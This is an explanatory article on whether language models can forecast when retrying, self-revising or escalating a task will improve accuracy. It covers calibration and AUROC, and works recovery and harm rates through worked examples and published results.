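# Can AI models predict whether retrying or self-correcting will help?

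## What a second attempt is and what there is to predict

In research on large language models, self-correction means having a model rework its own output without further training. It is one of several ways to use more computation on a task once a first answer exists. The model can also start over, or pass the task to a stronger model or a person. All of these take time and money, and any of them can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Since about 2023, researchers have studied when the extra work raises accuracy and, more recently, whether a model can predict when it will.

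Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, describe a software engineer who is considering having a coding agent, a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop, fix an error in an authentication service. Before the work starts, a copy of the model reads the bug report and the code and estimates a 72% chance of success. A copy that follows the work in progress estimates 78%. A reviewer that sees the finished patch (the proposed change to the code) estimates 92%, and another reviewer, told to look for bugs, estimates 85%, but the patch fails.

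Suppose the engineer does not know that yet. The patch is the agent's *initial answer*, and keeping it takes no further work. In a *revision*, the model tries again with the earlier answer in view, so it can fix a single faulty line but can also repeat a mistake about where the bug is. A *retry* is a fresh attempt that does not see the earlier one. The model again works from the bug report and the code alone, and any difference comes from randomness in how language models choose words. *Escalation* hands the task to a stronger model, a more expensive procedure or a person. It brings in skill or knowledge that the first model lacked, and whoever takes over may or may not see the failed patch.

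A *verifier* is anything that judges whether an answer is right, such as a unit test (a small program that runs the code and compares the result with the expected one), a proof checker or a second model. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gave the name *intrinsic self-correction* to revision without a verifier, in which the same model reworks its answer with no new information from tests, tools, people or other models. An agent does this if it rereads its patch and edits it, but not if it first runs the test suite and reads the error message. The reviewers in the engineer's case couldn't run the tests, so they had to judge the patch by reading the code.

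The timing of the decision also affects what information it can use. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, distinguishes a *gate*, a rule that decides for each task whether to make another attempt, from a rule that produces the revision first and then picks one of the two answers. A gate can use only the initial answer and traces of how the model produced it, such as its confidence. A rule that picks afterwards can compare both answers, but it can't save the compute used to generate the revision.

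### Wrong, fixable, and worth fixing

The engineer does not know whether the patch is wrong, whether another attempt would be right, or whether the improvement would justify its cost. The probability that the current answer is wrong is its *failure risk*. A high failure risk alone does not favour another attempt, because the cause of the failure may remain. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) names three possible causes of a coding agent's failure. The issue may be so hard that most models fail it, in which case it makes sense to stop or ask a person. The model may be weak, which favours switching to a stronger one. Or the model may have had a bad run on an issue it can solve, which is the only case where a retry makes sense.

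They illustrate the point with an imaginary agent that solves easy issues with probability 0.9 and hard ones with probability 0.1. Out of 100 issues, half of them easy and half hard, it fails on average 5 easy ones and 45 hard ones. A forecaster that only recognises hard issues predicts failure on all 50 and is right about 45. A retry fixes 10% of those 45 failures and 90% of the 5 easy ones, which the forecaster did not flag, so each group yields 4.5 fixes on average. The forecaster therefore predicts well which patches are wrong but is bad at predicting which ones a retry would fix.

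A forecast for a first attempt doesn't apply unchanged to a retry. By the same numbers, the agent has a 50% chance of solving a random issue on its first attempt. After a failure, a retry has an 18% chance of success (9 rescues from 50 failures), because the failure is evidence that the issue is hard.

Real failures can be just as hard to fix, even when the answers are known to be wrong. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), a language model retried 1,068 problems that it had got wrong. Retrying fixed 15.1% of them without a diagnosis of the error and 18.5% with one. On separate test problems, retrying with a diagnosis fixed only 12.3%.

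A second attempt can also make a right answer wrong. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) scores extra computation on each task as +1 if it corrects a wrong answer, −1 if it makes a right answer wrong and 0 if nothing changes. The average score is the *gain*, the change in the probability of a right answer. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) applies a similar standard to escalation, counting it as useful only if it turns a weak model's wrong answer into a right one. A real gate has to choose before the outcomes exist. Researchers often compare it with an *oracle*, a policy that has access to the true outcomes and so achieves the best possible result.

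Even a sizeable gain in the chance of success may not justify the cost of another attempt. Suppose another attempt costs $2 and would raise the chance of a working patch by 10 percentage points. If a working patch saves $50 of labour, the attempt returns $5 on average, but if it saves $10, the attempt returns only $1 and loses money. Zhang writes the general rule as a sum in which recovered answers count in favour of revising, while broken answers and computing costs count against it, with weights that the user sets. The user of a payment system, for example, would weight broken answers heavily.

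Forecasting also costs money. In the experiments of Kaddour and colleagues, an ordinary review of a finished patch cost $0.23 and a bug-hunting review cost $0.52. But going without a good forecast can also waste money. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents that work from the command line, found that agents typically kept going after they could no longer succeed. Those that were repairing the wrong problem continued for a median of 21 more steps.

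### Scoring a forecast

A forecast's sensitivity and calibration need separate measures. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) takes both terms from psychology and defines *sensitivity* as how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and *calibration* as how well confidence reflects the actual probability of being right.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the patches it gives an 80% chance of working will work. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts forecasts into bands and averages the gap between each band's mean forecast and its success rate. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, with success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better.

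Most studies measure sensitivity with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that AUROC measures discrimination, not calibration.

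Suppose an agent writes ten patches, of which four work. It estimates the chance of working at 97, 95, 93 and 90% for the working patches, and at 91, 88, 86, 84, 80 and 76% for the broken ones. The working patch has the higher estimate in 23 of the 24 possible pairs of a working and a broken patch (the exception is the 90 against the 91), so the AUROC is 0.96. But the average estimate is 88% and only 40% of the patches work, which gives a poor Brier score of 0.43. Always predicting 40% would give a better Brier score, 0.24, but an AUROC of only 0.5, because it wouldn't distinguish between the patches.

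Whether the overconfidence matters depends on how the ratings are used. An engineer with time to recheck six patches can pick the six with the lowest ratings and will find five of the six broken ones. But a rule that retries whenever the rating falls below 50% will never trigger a retry, because no rating is that low.

Overconfidence is also the easier defect to fix. Platt scaling uses past outcomes to fit a curve that converts raw ratings into realistic probabilities. In a study by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed finished patches and rated their chance of working at 73% on average, but only 35% worked. Rescaling cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01 but didn't change the order of the ratings, which had an AUROC of 0.58, not much better than guessing.

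AUROC can make a forecast of a rare event look better than it is. Suppose a retry would fix 20 out of 1,000 tasks, and a gate picks 100 tasks to retry, including 15 of those 20. Its *recall*, the share of worthwhile cases it finds, is 75%, and it wrongly picks fewer than 9% of the other tasks, which looks good on a receiver operating characteristic curve. But its *precision*, the share of its picks that are correct, is 15%, so 85 of the 100 retries fix nothing.

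AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages precision over all levels of recall. Its chance level is the share of positive cases (*Precision-Recall Curve (PRC) Classification Trees*, 2020), which here is 0.02 rather than 0.5. AUPRC also depends on which cases count as positive. *STEP* (2026) defines one version for right answers and another for errors, and scores from the two are not directly comparable.

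McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, proved that the rarity of positive cases is the wrong criterion for preferring AUPRC, though it is commonly recommended. Correcting a pair of neighbouring cases that a score has ranked in the wrong order improves AUROC by the same amount wherever the pair sits, but improves AUPRC more the nearer the pair is to the top. AUPRC therefore suits someone who can make only a few retries and needs the top of the list to be right. It is a poor guide for someone who must not miss a failure, since missed failures sit lower in the list. *Auditing the Judge* avoids some of this problem by stating its claims at fixed budgets, on the ground that AUROC averages over every possible budget and a working system has just one.

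A score that predicts one outcome well can predict another badly. In the imaginary world of Shi and Assunção, a score that recognises hard issues predicts failure with an AUROC of 0.90. Among the failures alone, the same score predicts which ones a retry would rescue with an AUROC of 0.26, far worse than guessing, because half of the rescues come from easy issues, which the score ranks last.

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found a similar pattern in three small open models, using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes could tell whether the experimenters had planted an error, with AUROCs from 0.985 to 0.994. But they predicted whether the planted error would turn a right answer into a wrong one at about chance level, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.53.

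### Self-Refine, Reflexion and the reaction

Interest in second attempts grew quickly after two papers published in March 2023. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model writes a draft, writes feedback on it and rewrites it, for up to four rounds, with no outside feedback. Across seven tasks, with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, results improved by about 20 percentage points on average. GPT-4's preference score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had agents write a short note after each failure and keep it in context for the next trial, so the method falls somewhere between a retry and a revision. Reflexion used outside feedback for much of its work. On HotPotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the agent learned after each trial whether its answer matched the reference answer. On programming tasks,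 it ran tests that it had written itself. In AlfWorld, a text game about household chores, it used either a hand-written rule or the model's own judgement to decide when to reflect. GPT-4 solved 91% of HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, with Reflexion and 80% without it. Neither method needed any training, and both fitted the attractive hypothesis that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it.

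The original results already showed weaknesses. On maths problems Self-Refine gained 0.2 points at most, and ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" 94% of the time; the gain rose above 5 points when an outside source flagged the wrong answers. On 50 hard Rust problems, Reflexion without its tests lowered GPT-4's score from 60% to 52%, while the full method raised it to 68%. Huang and colleagues then found that the models of 2023 could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that Reflexion's gains on reasoning had relied on the true answers. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) classed Self-Refine as intrinsic, Reflexion's question answering as dependent on information that no real application has, and its programming as a fair use of an outside tool. Outside a few unusually suitable tasks, the survey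 found no study in which a model corrected itself successfully using feedback from prompting alone, whereas reliable external feedback worked well and large-scale fine-tuning could also teach the skill. It identified the feedback as the bottleneck, which is consistent with the failures that Madaan and colleagues had examined by hand. In 33% of them the feedback put the error in the wrong place, in 61% it proposed the wrong fix, and in only 6% did the model apply a good suggestion incorrectly.

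## How recoveries and new errors decide whether revision pays

A revision can fix a wrong answer, make a right answer wrong, or leave correctness unchanged. Comparing total scores before and after revision shows only the difference between the number of answers fixed and the number made wrong. Reitich (2026) notes in *Correction and Corruption* that when GPT-4 fell from 191 to 183 right answers out of 200 in experiments by Huang and colleagues, it could have fixed anywhere from zero to nine answers. Counting the two effects separately requires comparing the original and revised answers on each task.

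The *recovery rate*, r, is the share of initially wrong answers that the second attempt makes right. The *harm rate*, h, is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong. If the initial accuracy is a, a share 1 − a of all tasks starts out wrong and revision fixes r of them, while a share a starts out right and revision breaks h of them. Therefore:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h

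This identity is simple arithmetic, so it holds exactly for any set of tasks with both answers on record. Zhang uses it to compare revisions by 29 open models.

Suppose revision fixes 40% of wrong answers and breaks 5% of right ones. A model that starts with 500 right answers out of 1,000 gains 200 and loses 25, so its accuracy rises by 17.5 percentage points. A model that starts with 950 right answers has only 50 wrong ones to fix. It gains 20 and loses 47.5 on average, and its accuracy falls by 2.75 points.

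### The break-even point

Revision leaves accuracy unchanged when (1 − a) × r = a × h, or when initial accuracy is r / (r + h). In the example, this is 0.40 / 0.45, or about 89%. Revision raises accuracy if initial accuracy is below this threshold and lowers it if initial accuracy is above.

Equivalently, revision raises accuracy when r / h > a / (1 − a). The right-hand side is the ratio of correct to wrong answers, which is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 95%, it therefore takes 19 points of recovery to offset each point of harm. If the harm rate at that accuracy is above 1/19, or about 5.3%, revision lowers accuracy even if it fixes every wrong answer.

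*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the recovery rate and the harm rate for eleven models, using a prompt that only asked the question again. Its *critique score* is the recovery rate, and its *confidence level* is the share of right answers that stay right, so the harm rate is 1 minus the confidence level. The table gives some of its results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with break-even points calculated from the two rates.

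| Model | Initial accuracy | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Break-even point | Accuracy after revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-7B | 61.2% | 5.6% | 4.1% | 58% | 60.9% |
| Llama3-8B | 71.0% | 44.9% | 8.3% | 84% | 78.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 90.7% | 48.1% | 2.7% | 95% | 92.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 23.9% | 3.2% | 88% | 92.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.7% | 7.5% | 0.1% | 99% | 95.9% |

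GPT-4 Turbo changed right answers to wrong ones less than half as often as Llama3-8B, but it lost 1.5 points while Llama3-8B gained 7.1. Much of the difference comes from their starting accuracy, which was 93.6% for GPT-4 Turbo and 71% for Llama3-8B. If they had swapped starting accuracies but kept the same rates of fixing wrong answers and spoiling right ones, GPT-4 Turbo would have gained 4.7 points and Llama3-8B would have lost 4.9. But a low starting accuracy doesn't guarantee a gain. DeepSeek-7B initially got 39% of the problems wrong and still lost slightly, because it fixed so few of them. Qwen2.5-72B also fixed few, but it spoiled only about one right answer in a thousand and gained slightly.

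The prompt affects both rates. When Yang and colleagues told Llama3-8B to look for errors, its recovery rate on GSM8K rose from 44.9% to 47.9%, but its harm rate rose from 8.3% to 22.3%. By the identity, these changes turn the 7.1-point gain into a loss of about 2 points. A prompt that encouraged confidence lowered the harm rate to 6.5% and the recovery rate to 32.9%, for a gain of about 5 points. Yang and colleagues found that prompts could rarely improve both rates at once.

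Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, independently derived the same break-even condition. They treat it as a stability threshold, where a system should keep revising only while the ratio of recovery to harm exceeds a / (1 − a). They tested models on two maths datasets and a set of multi-step yes-or-no questions. Only o3-mini (+3.4 points), Claude Opus 4.6 (+0.6) and o4-mini (no change) avoided a loss, while the others, including GPT-5, became less accurate. A harm rate of about 0.5% separated the two groups.

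The harm rate a model can have before revision lowers its accuracy depends on its initial accuracy and recovery rate, so the 0.5% limit doesn't apply to every model. At 95% accuracy and 10% recovery, the limit is about 0.5%. For Llama3-8B, which had 71% accuracy and 45% recovery, it was 18%.

Liu and Meng also changed the harm rate directly. GPT-4o-mini lost 6.2 points when it revised its answers, with a harm rate of 2%. A prompt that made it verify first cut the harm rate to 0% and turned the loss into a gain of 0.2 points. A harm rate of 2% can lower the score by at most 2 points in one round, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds. The gain from the new prompt was tiny, and Liu and Meng suspect that larger gains need a higher recovery rate, which probably has to come from training.

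### Repeated rounds

If a model revises again, its accuracy after one round is the starting point for the next. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, assume that the two rates stay constant. Accuracy after round t is then:

a(t) = a(t − 1) × (1 − h) + (1 − a(t − 1)) × r

Accuracy stops changing when recoveries and new errors cancel out, which is at the same break-even point, B = r / (r + h). Subtracting B from both sides shows that each round multiplies the distance from B by 1 − r − h, so that:

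a(t) = B + (1 − r − h)^t × (a(0) − B)

If each round of revision corrects 40% of wrong answers and breaks 5% of right ones, accuracy approaches 88.9%, and each round multiplies the remaining gap by 0.55. A model that starts at 50% moves to 67.5%, 77.1% and 82.4% in three rounds, while one that starts at 95% drops to 92.3%, 90.7% and 89.9%. At 88.9%, accuracy stops changing, but each round still fixes the answers to 4.4% of all tasks and breaks the answers to another 4.4%.

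If a model's accuracy starts above this limit, it falls towards it, although Yang and colleagues call the limit an upper bound. They saw such a fall when they asked Llama3-8B "Are you sure?" on GSM8K. If a perfect verifier protects every right answer, the harm rate is zero, and the limit becomes 100% as long as every wrong answer has some chance of recovery.

To test the model, they estimated the rates from a single round and compared the predicted curve with the results of five actual rounds. They tested eight AI models and eight datasets, though not every combination, and the curves matched closely. They also set Llama3-8B's initial accuracy to six values between 0% and 100%, and it converged to the same final accuracy each time.

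Their direct evidence that the rates stay constant is weaker, because it comes only from Llama3-8B. Their set-up also makes constant rates more likely, since the model sees only its latest answer in each round. An agent that sees all its earlier attempts could behave differently in the fifth round than in the first.

The average recovery rate can fall between rounds even if each question's chance of recovery stays the same. Suppose that half of 100 wrong answers have an 80% chance of recovery and the other half have none. The first round fixes 40 answers, or 40%. Only 10 of the remaining 60 are fixable, so the second round fixes 8, or 13%.

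In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), which gave each model 500 maths problems, one model followed this pattern and another didn't. A DeepSeek model fixed 5 of its 30 errors in a single revision and 6 with up to three rounds. It would have fixed about 13 if each round had fixed the same share of the remaining errors. GPT-3.5 fixed 45 of its 168 errors in a single revision and 114 with up to three rounds, slightly more than the 102 expected at a constant rate. The comparison is rough because the repeated rounds included a verification step.

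Other studies also found that the first round matters most. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), which redirects a model's reasoning by inserting an extra turn, the first correction brought most of the improvement. When the method always replaced the old answer, Qwen3-4B kept improving over three rounds, but Qwen3-8B peaked in the second and dipped slightly in the third. Constant rates can't produce two rises and then a fall, because accuracy would either keep moving towards its limit or, if r + h exceeds 1, change direction every round. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) ran up to five passes and found that new information fell to nearly zero after the first revision, even when a different model revised the answer.

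### Carrying the rates over to other tasks

Reitich tested how much the rates depend on the set-up, using two open models and 500 arithmetic problems. Each model solved the problems alone, then again with the other model's written solutions in view. After seeing Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers but broke 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. After seeing Llama's solutions, Mistral fixed 263 of its 327 wrong answers and broke only 10 of its 173 right ones, so its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

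Initial accuracy alone doesn't explain the contrast, because both rates changed too. The harm rate was 27% in one direction and 6% in the other. Mistral's large gain is also of limited use, because Llama 3.2 alone already scored 83.8%, and someone with access to both models would gain just 1.4 points from the extra step.

The rates also varied with problem difficulty. Reitich generated three sets of arithmetic problems with five levels of nesting, measured the rates on two sets and predicted accuracy on the third. For Mistral with Llama 3.2's help, predictions from a single pair of rates had an average error of 0.8 points when the test set had the same mix of levels. The error was small partly because errors at different levels cancelled out. When the test set had only one level, the average error rose to 7.1 points, even though the prediction used the correct initial accuracy for that level.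 Using separate rates for each level reduced the average error on single-level sets to 3.7 points.

A chain of two steps had the same problem. Mistral answered with Llama 3.2's help, then a third model, Qwen 2.5, checked the answer and replaced it if it seemed wrong. Estimates of the final accuracy made by multiplying the rates of the two steps were off by 12.1 points on pairs of linear equations and by 10.7 points on the most deeply nested arithmetic. Using separate rates for each type of problem reduced these errors to 1.7 and 6.2 points.

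Real tasks have no given nesting level, and it isn't obvious which ones will gain from revision. On *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials-science questions, revision by five models made 342 answers worse and 233 better. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones, which may be because the models had more right answers to lose on the easy questions. In 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had identified a problem that didn't exist.

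Reitich found a hint of the opposite on GSM8K, in a test where Llama 3.2 wrote two answers and Qwen 2.5 chose between them. Overall accuracy rose from 71.8% to 74.0%, but the longest problems, with six or more sentences, had a net loss of three answers out of 134. These problems had the most room for improvement, since their initial accuracy of 54% was the lowest of any group, but they also had the lowest recovery rate and the highest harm rate. A loss of three answers could easily be chance, and Reitich chose sentence count after trying six features. Still, the result shows why hard tasks aren't necessarily the best ones to revise.

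Extra information can raise the harm rate as well. When Llama 3.2 revised 357 Python programs that already passed their tests, it broke 28 of them. When it also saw material Mistral had written to help, it broke 100. The experiment left out failing programs, so it doesn't show whether the material would have helped fix them.

### What a pilot sample can forecast

A developer can run a revision procedure on a sample of tasks with known answers, count the recoveries and new errors, and forecast the net change on similar tasks. The sample has to be fairly large. Suppose a model initially answers 95% of tasks correctly, and revision fixes 40% of its wrong answers but spoils 5% of its right ones. A pilot of 200 tasks would produce about 4 recoveries and 9 or 10 new errors. The margin of error on the estimated change is about 3.6 points, which is more than the true loss of 2.75 points. With 1,000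 tasks the margin shrinks to 1.6 points, which is enough to detect the loss in most pilots.

The recovery rate is especially hard to estimate for an accurate model because there are few errors to measure it on. The DeepSeek model in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* had 94% accuracy and recovered from 5 of its 30 errors, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 35% for the recovery rate. Revision would lower accuracy at harm rates above 0.4% if the true recovery rate were 6%, and above 2.2% if it were 35%.

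Scoring can also mislead. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) found that many apparent recoveries were repairs of the answer's format. If the first response runs out of space before stating its answer, a scoring program marks it wrong, and a revision that just states the answer counts as a recovery. In the 12 combinations of model and task where unreadable answers were common, these format effects outweighed changes between readable answers. For two much larger models, apparent gains reached 27.5 points, but there was no net gain on tasks where both answers were readable. A pilot should therefore count unreadable answers separately.

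Even a large, clean pilot doesn't show which tasks to revise. If revision fixes 40% of wrong answers, each wrong answer might have a 40% chance of being fixed, and then no gate could predict which ones revision will fix. Or revision might always fix the same 40% and never fix the rest, and then a gate could in principle find all the fixable ones. A single before-and-after comparison gives the same result in both cases, but revising each task several times would distinguish them.

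A gate that selects which answers to revise can sometimes raise accuracy when revising every answer would lower it. Chen and colleagues extend the identity by multiplying the recoveries by the share of wrong answers that the gate selects, and the new errors by the share of right answers that it selects. At 95% accuracy, with the same 40% recovery rate and 5% new-error rate, the gate has to select wrong answers at least 2.4 times as often as right ones to raise accuracy. If it selects 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, then out of 1,000 tasks it revises 30 wrong answers and 95 right ones. It fixes 12 and breaks about 5, which raises accuracy by 0.7 percentage points.

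This assumes that the selected answers recover at the average rate. If the gate mainly detects hard problems, like the forecaster in Shi and Assunção's example, those answers will recover less often, and the gain disappears below a recovery rate of about 16%.

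## Revision without outside feedback

A model that revises its answers without test results or other new information has to decide for itself whether to keep or change each one. Each decision is in effect a forecast of which version is more likely to be right. The best-known early experiments, from 2023, evaluated these decisions mainly by total scores.

Huang and colleagues had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and then use the review to answer again, with up to two rounds of review and revision. The questions came from GSM8K, HotPotQA and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. They tested GPT-3.5 on the full tests and, to save money, GPT-4 on a random sample of 200 questions from each (100 for HotPotQA).

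The researchers first reproduced the earlier gains that had relied on the true answers. In that setup, a model revised only while its answer was wrong, so it could not change a right answer to a wrong one. GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. When the models had to decide for themselves whether to change an answer, no score rose. After one round, GPT-3.5 fell to 75.1% on GSM8K and 38.1% on CommonSenseQA, so it must have abandoned at least about half of its right answers on CommonSenseQA. Changing the wording of the review prompt didn't produce a gain either.

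In the first round of revision on GSM8K, GPT-4 fell from 191 to 183 right answers out of 200. It could have fixed anywhere from none to all nine of its wrong answers, so it broke between 8 and 17 right ones, a harm rate of 4% to 9%. A perfect gate would have kept the score at 191 if GPT-4 fixed none, and raised it to 200 if it fixed all nine. In the run that used the correct answers, GPT-4 reached 195, so it fixed four of its nine errors. If it fixed about as many when it decided for itself, it broke about 12 right answers. But that is a guess from nine errors, and GPT-4's answers varied randomly between runs.

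Huang and colleagues also found two unfair comparisons in earlier work. In one Self-Refine task, the model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the feedback prompt made clear that it had to use them all. In their replication, revision raised the share of concepts used from 53.0% to 61.1%. Putting the full instruction in the first prompt raised it to 81.8% without any revision, and revising then lowered it to 75.1%. The second comparison did not account for the number of responses each method used. When several copies of GPT-3.5 debated GSM8K problems, they scored 83.0% with nine responses per problem, while a majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

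### Finding an error and fixing it

Huang and colleagues attributed the losses to the models' inability to tell whether their reasoning was correct. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested that explanation in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* by measuring how well models find mistakes separately from how well they correct them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, each labelled with the location of its first mistake, if any. In one solution, PaLM 2 sorts four words alphabetically and loses one in the fourth step. Non-expert annotators agreed almost perfectly on where such mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of five models, located the mistake exactly, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 52.9% of cases.

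Models raised many more false alarms on flawless solutions when they reasoned about every step separately than when they judged the whole solution at once. Tyen and colleagues suspect that each extra check is another chance to report a mistake that isn't there.

The model was better at fixing mistakes than at finding them. When Tyen and colleagues gave it the true location of the first mistake, accuracy rose on all five tasks and few right answers were lost. That is a lot of help, though, because the location reveals both that the solution has an error and which steps are safe to keep. Tyen and colleagues also trained a small classifier on other tasks, and it found mistakes better than a prompted large model did, so the solutions contained signs of error that the large models missed.

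Models' difficulty with revision is only partly due to not knowing the right answer. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reached the conclusion in its title even for models that could see a correct solution. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave small models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) the right answer to each problem the models had got wrong and had them write a hint that didn't reveal it. When the same model retried the problem with the hint, accuracy rose by only 4.4% on average. That figure probably overstates the hints' benefit, because the models retried only problems they had failed, so accuracy couldn't fall, and retrying without a hint would also have solved some of them.

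*Reflection or Re-Generation?* compared five language models with human crowdworkers on the same revision tasks. One task, MalAlgoQA, was to choose which of four rationales fits a given answer to a maths question. The humans' average accuracy rose from 83.0% to 88.0% when they revised, while the models' changes ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 0.5. On a second task, guessing the star rating of a film review, revision reduced the humans' squared error by 18% and increased every model's by 5% to 29%. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, tested later on MalAlgoQA, lost 0.4 and 1.1 points respectively.

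The humans had some advantages in this comparison. Their first film ratings were worse than those of any model, so they had more room to improve. The prompt also presented the earlier answer as another annotator's work, with an instruction to agree or disagree. With a neutral prompt that allowed changes only for a specific error, models revised film ratings much less often, and their accuracy fell less.

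The study ran each model ten times with its earlier answer in view and, as a control, ten times without it. On MalAlgoQA, revision did not differ significantly from a fresh attempt for four of the five models, and it was 2 points worse for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On TISER, a test of reasoning about the order of events, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54.8% with revision and 53.0% with fresh attempts. That improvement was significant by the paper's own test, although the paper says that revision never gave a significant improvement.

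The models did detect many of their errors. On MalAlgoQA, they were roughly 3 to 21 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. On the film ratings, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6. To measure separately how well the models could fix errors, the study then told them whether each MalAlgoQA answer was right or wrong. The models kept at least 97% of their right answers. With one of the four options ruled out, random guessing would fix a third of the wrong ones. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 37%, and GPT-4o matched guessing at 33%, while Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B fixed only 17%. For those last two, the feedback helped more by preserving right answers than by fixing wrong ones.

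### When judging is easier than producing

A simple model explains how a system can detect its errors and still gain nothing. Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a particular question correctly, and that a revised answer is a new draw with the same probability. It replaces a wrong answer with probability w and a right answer with probability c. Its recovery rate on that question is then w × p and its harm rate is c × (1 − p). Putting these into the accounting identity gives:

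gain = p × (1 − p) × (w − c)

If the model replaces right and wrong answers equally often (w = c), the gain is zero, however many answers it changes. If p is 0.8 and the model replaces 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, accuracy rises by 8 percentage points. But if the model always gets a question wrong, p is zero and detecting the error doesn't help. That fits the MalAlgoQA results, where models changed their wrong answers far more often than their right ones, but seldom to the right option.

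Revision can therefore help in two ways. The model may judge its answers well enough to change wrong ones more often than right ones, on questions where it has some chance of answering correctly. Or the second answer may be better than the first, for example because the model reasons for longer.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave a name to the benefit of judging. The *generation-verification gap* is the change in average accuracy when a model weights its answers by its own grades. In the simplest version, the model discards the answers it grades poorly:

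gap = accuracy of the answers it keeps − accuracy of all its answers

Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 60 are right, and keeps 50 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. Of the kept answers, 71% are right, so the gap in accuracy between the kept answers and the full set is 11 points. If the model keeps three quarters of each group instead, 60% of the kept answers are right and the gap is zero. The gap measures how well a model selects from many answers rather than how well it rewrites one, but revision also depends on telling right answers from wrong ones.

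Song and colleagues had models write 128 answers to each question and grade each answer once. On trivia questions, using these grades to select answers raised accuracy by less than 1 point for Qwen-2 models of every size, including the largest, which answered 41% correctly. Checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as recalling it. On small sudoku puzzles, where checking only means looking for repeated numbers, the largest Qwen-2 model's accuracy rose from 8.8% to 25.8%. The three smaller models gained nothing, so a task that is easy to check in theory can still be too hard for a particular model to check.

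Revising without outside information can still reveal a model's mistakes, because the model has done only a limited amount of work on the question. For example, checking a sudoku grid can reveal a mistake even though the grid contains nothing new. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* argues that this kind of revision can't reduce uncertainty about the right answer. That would be true if the model had already drawn every conclusion from the question.

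Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, looked for tasks where this happens. One task was Boolean satisfiability (SAT), finding true-or-false values that satisfy every clause of a logical formula. This can be very hard, but checking a proposed solution only requires going through the clauses one by one. Another task was answering multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. The table gives recovery and harm rates calculated from their counts.

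| Model | SAT accuracy | SAT recovery | SAT harm | HLE accuracy | HLE recovery | HLE harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large | 35% → 65% | 50% | 6% | 9.5% → 12.5% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% → 94% | 74% | 0% | 11.0% → 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79% → 93% | 68% | 0.5% | 13.5% → 20.0% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61% → 83% | 58% | 0.7% | 16.5% → 23.5% | 19% | 52% |
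| Gemini Pro | 97% → 100% | 100% | 0% | 34.2% → 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

Accuracy rose in every row on both tests, but for different reasons. On SAT, the models corrected at least half of their errors and kept nearly all their right answers. On HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed more than three quarters of its right answers to wrong ones and still gained 2.5 points, because so few of its answers were right at the start. This looks more like reshuffling answers than correcting them. A model that corrected errors and lost right answers at the same rates, but started at 50% accuracy, would lose about 32 points.

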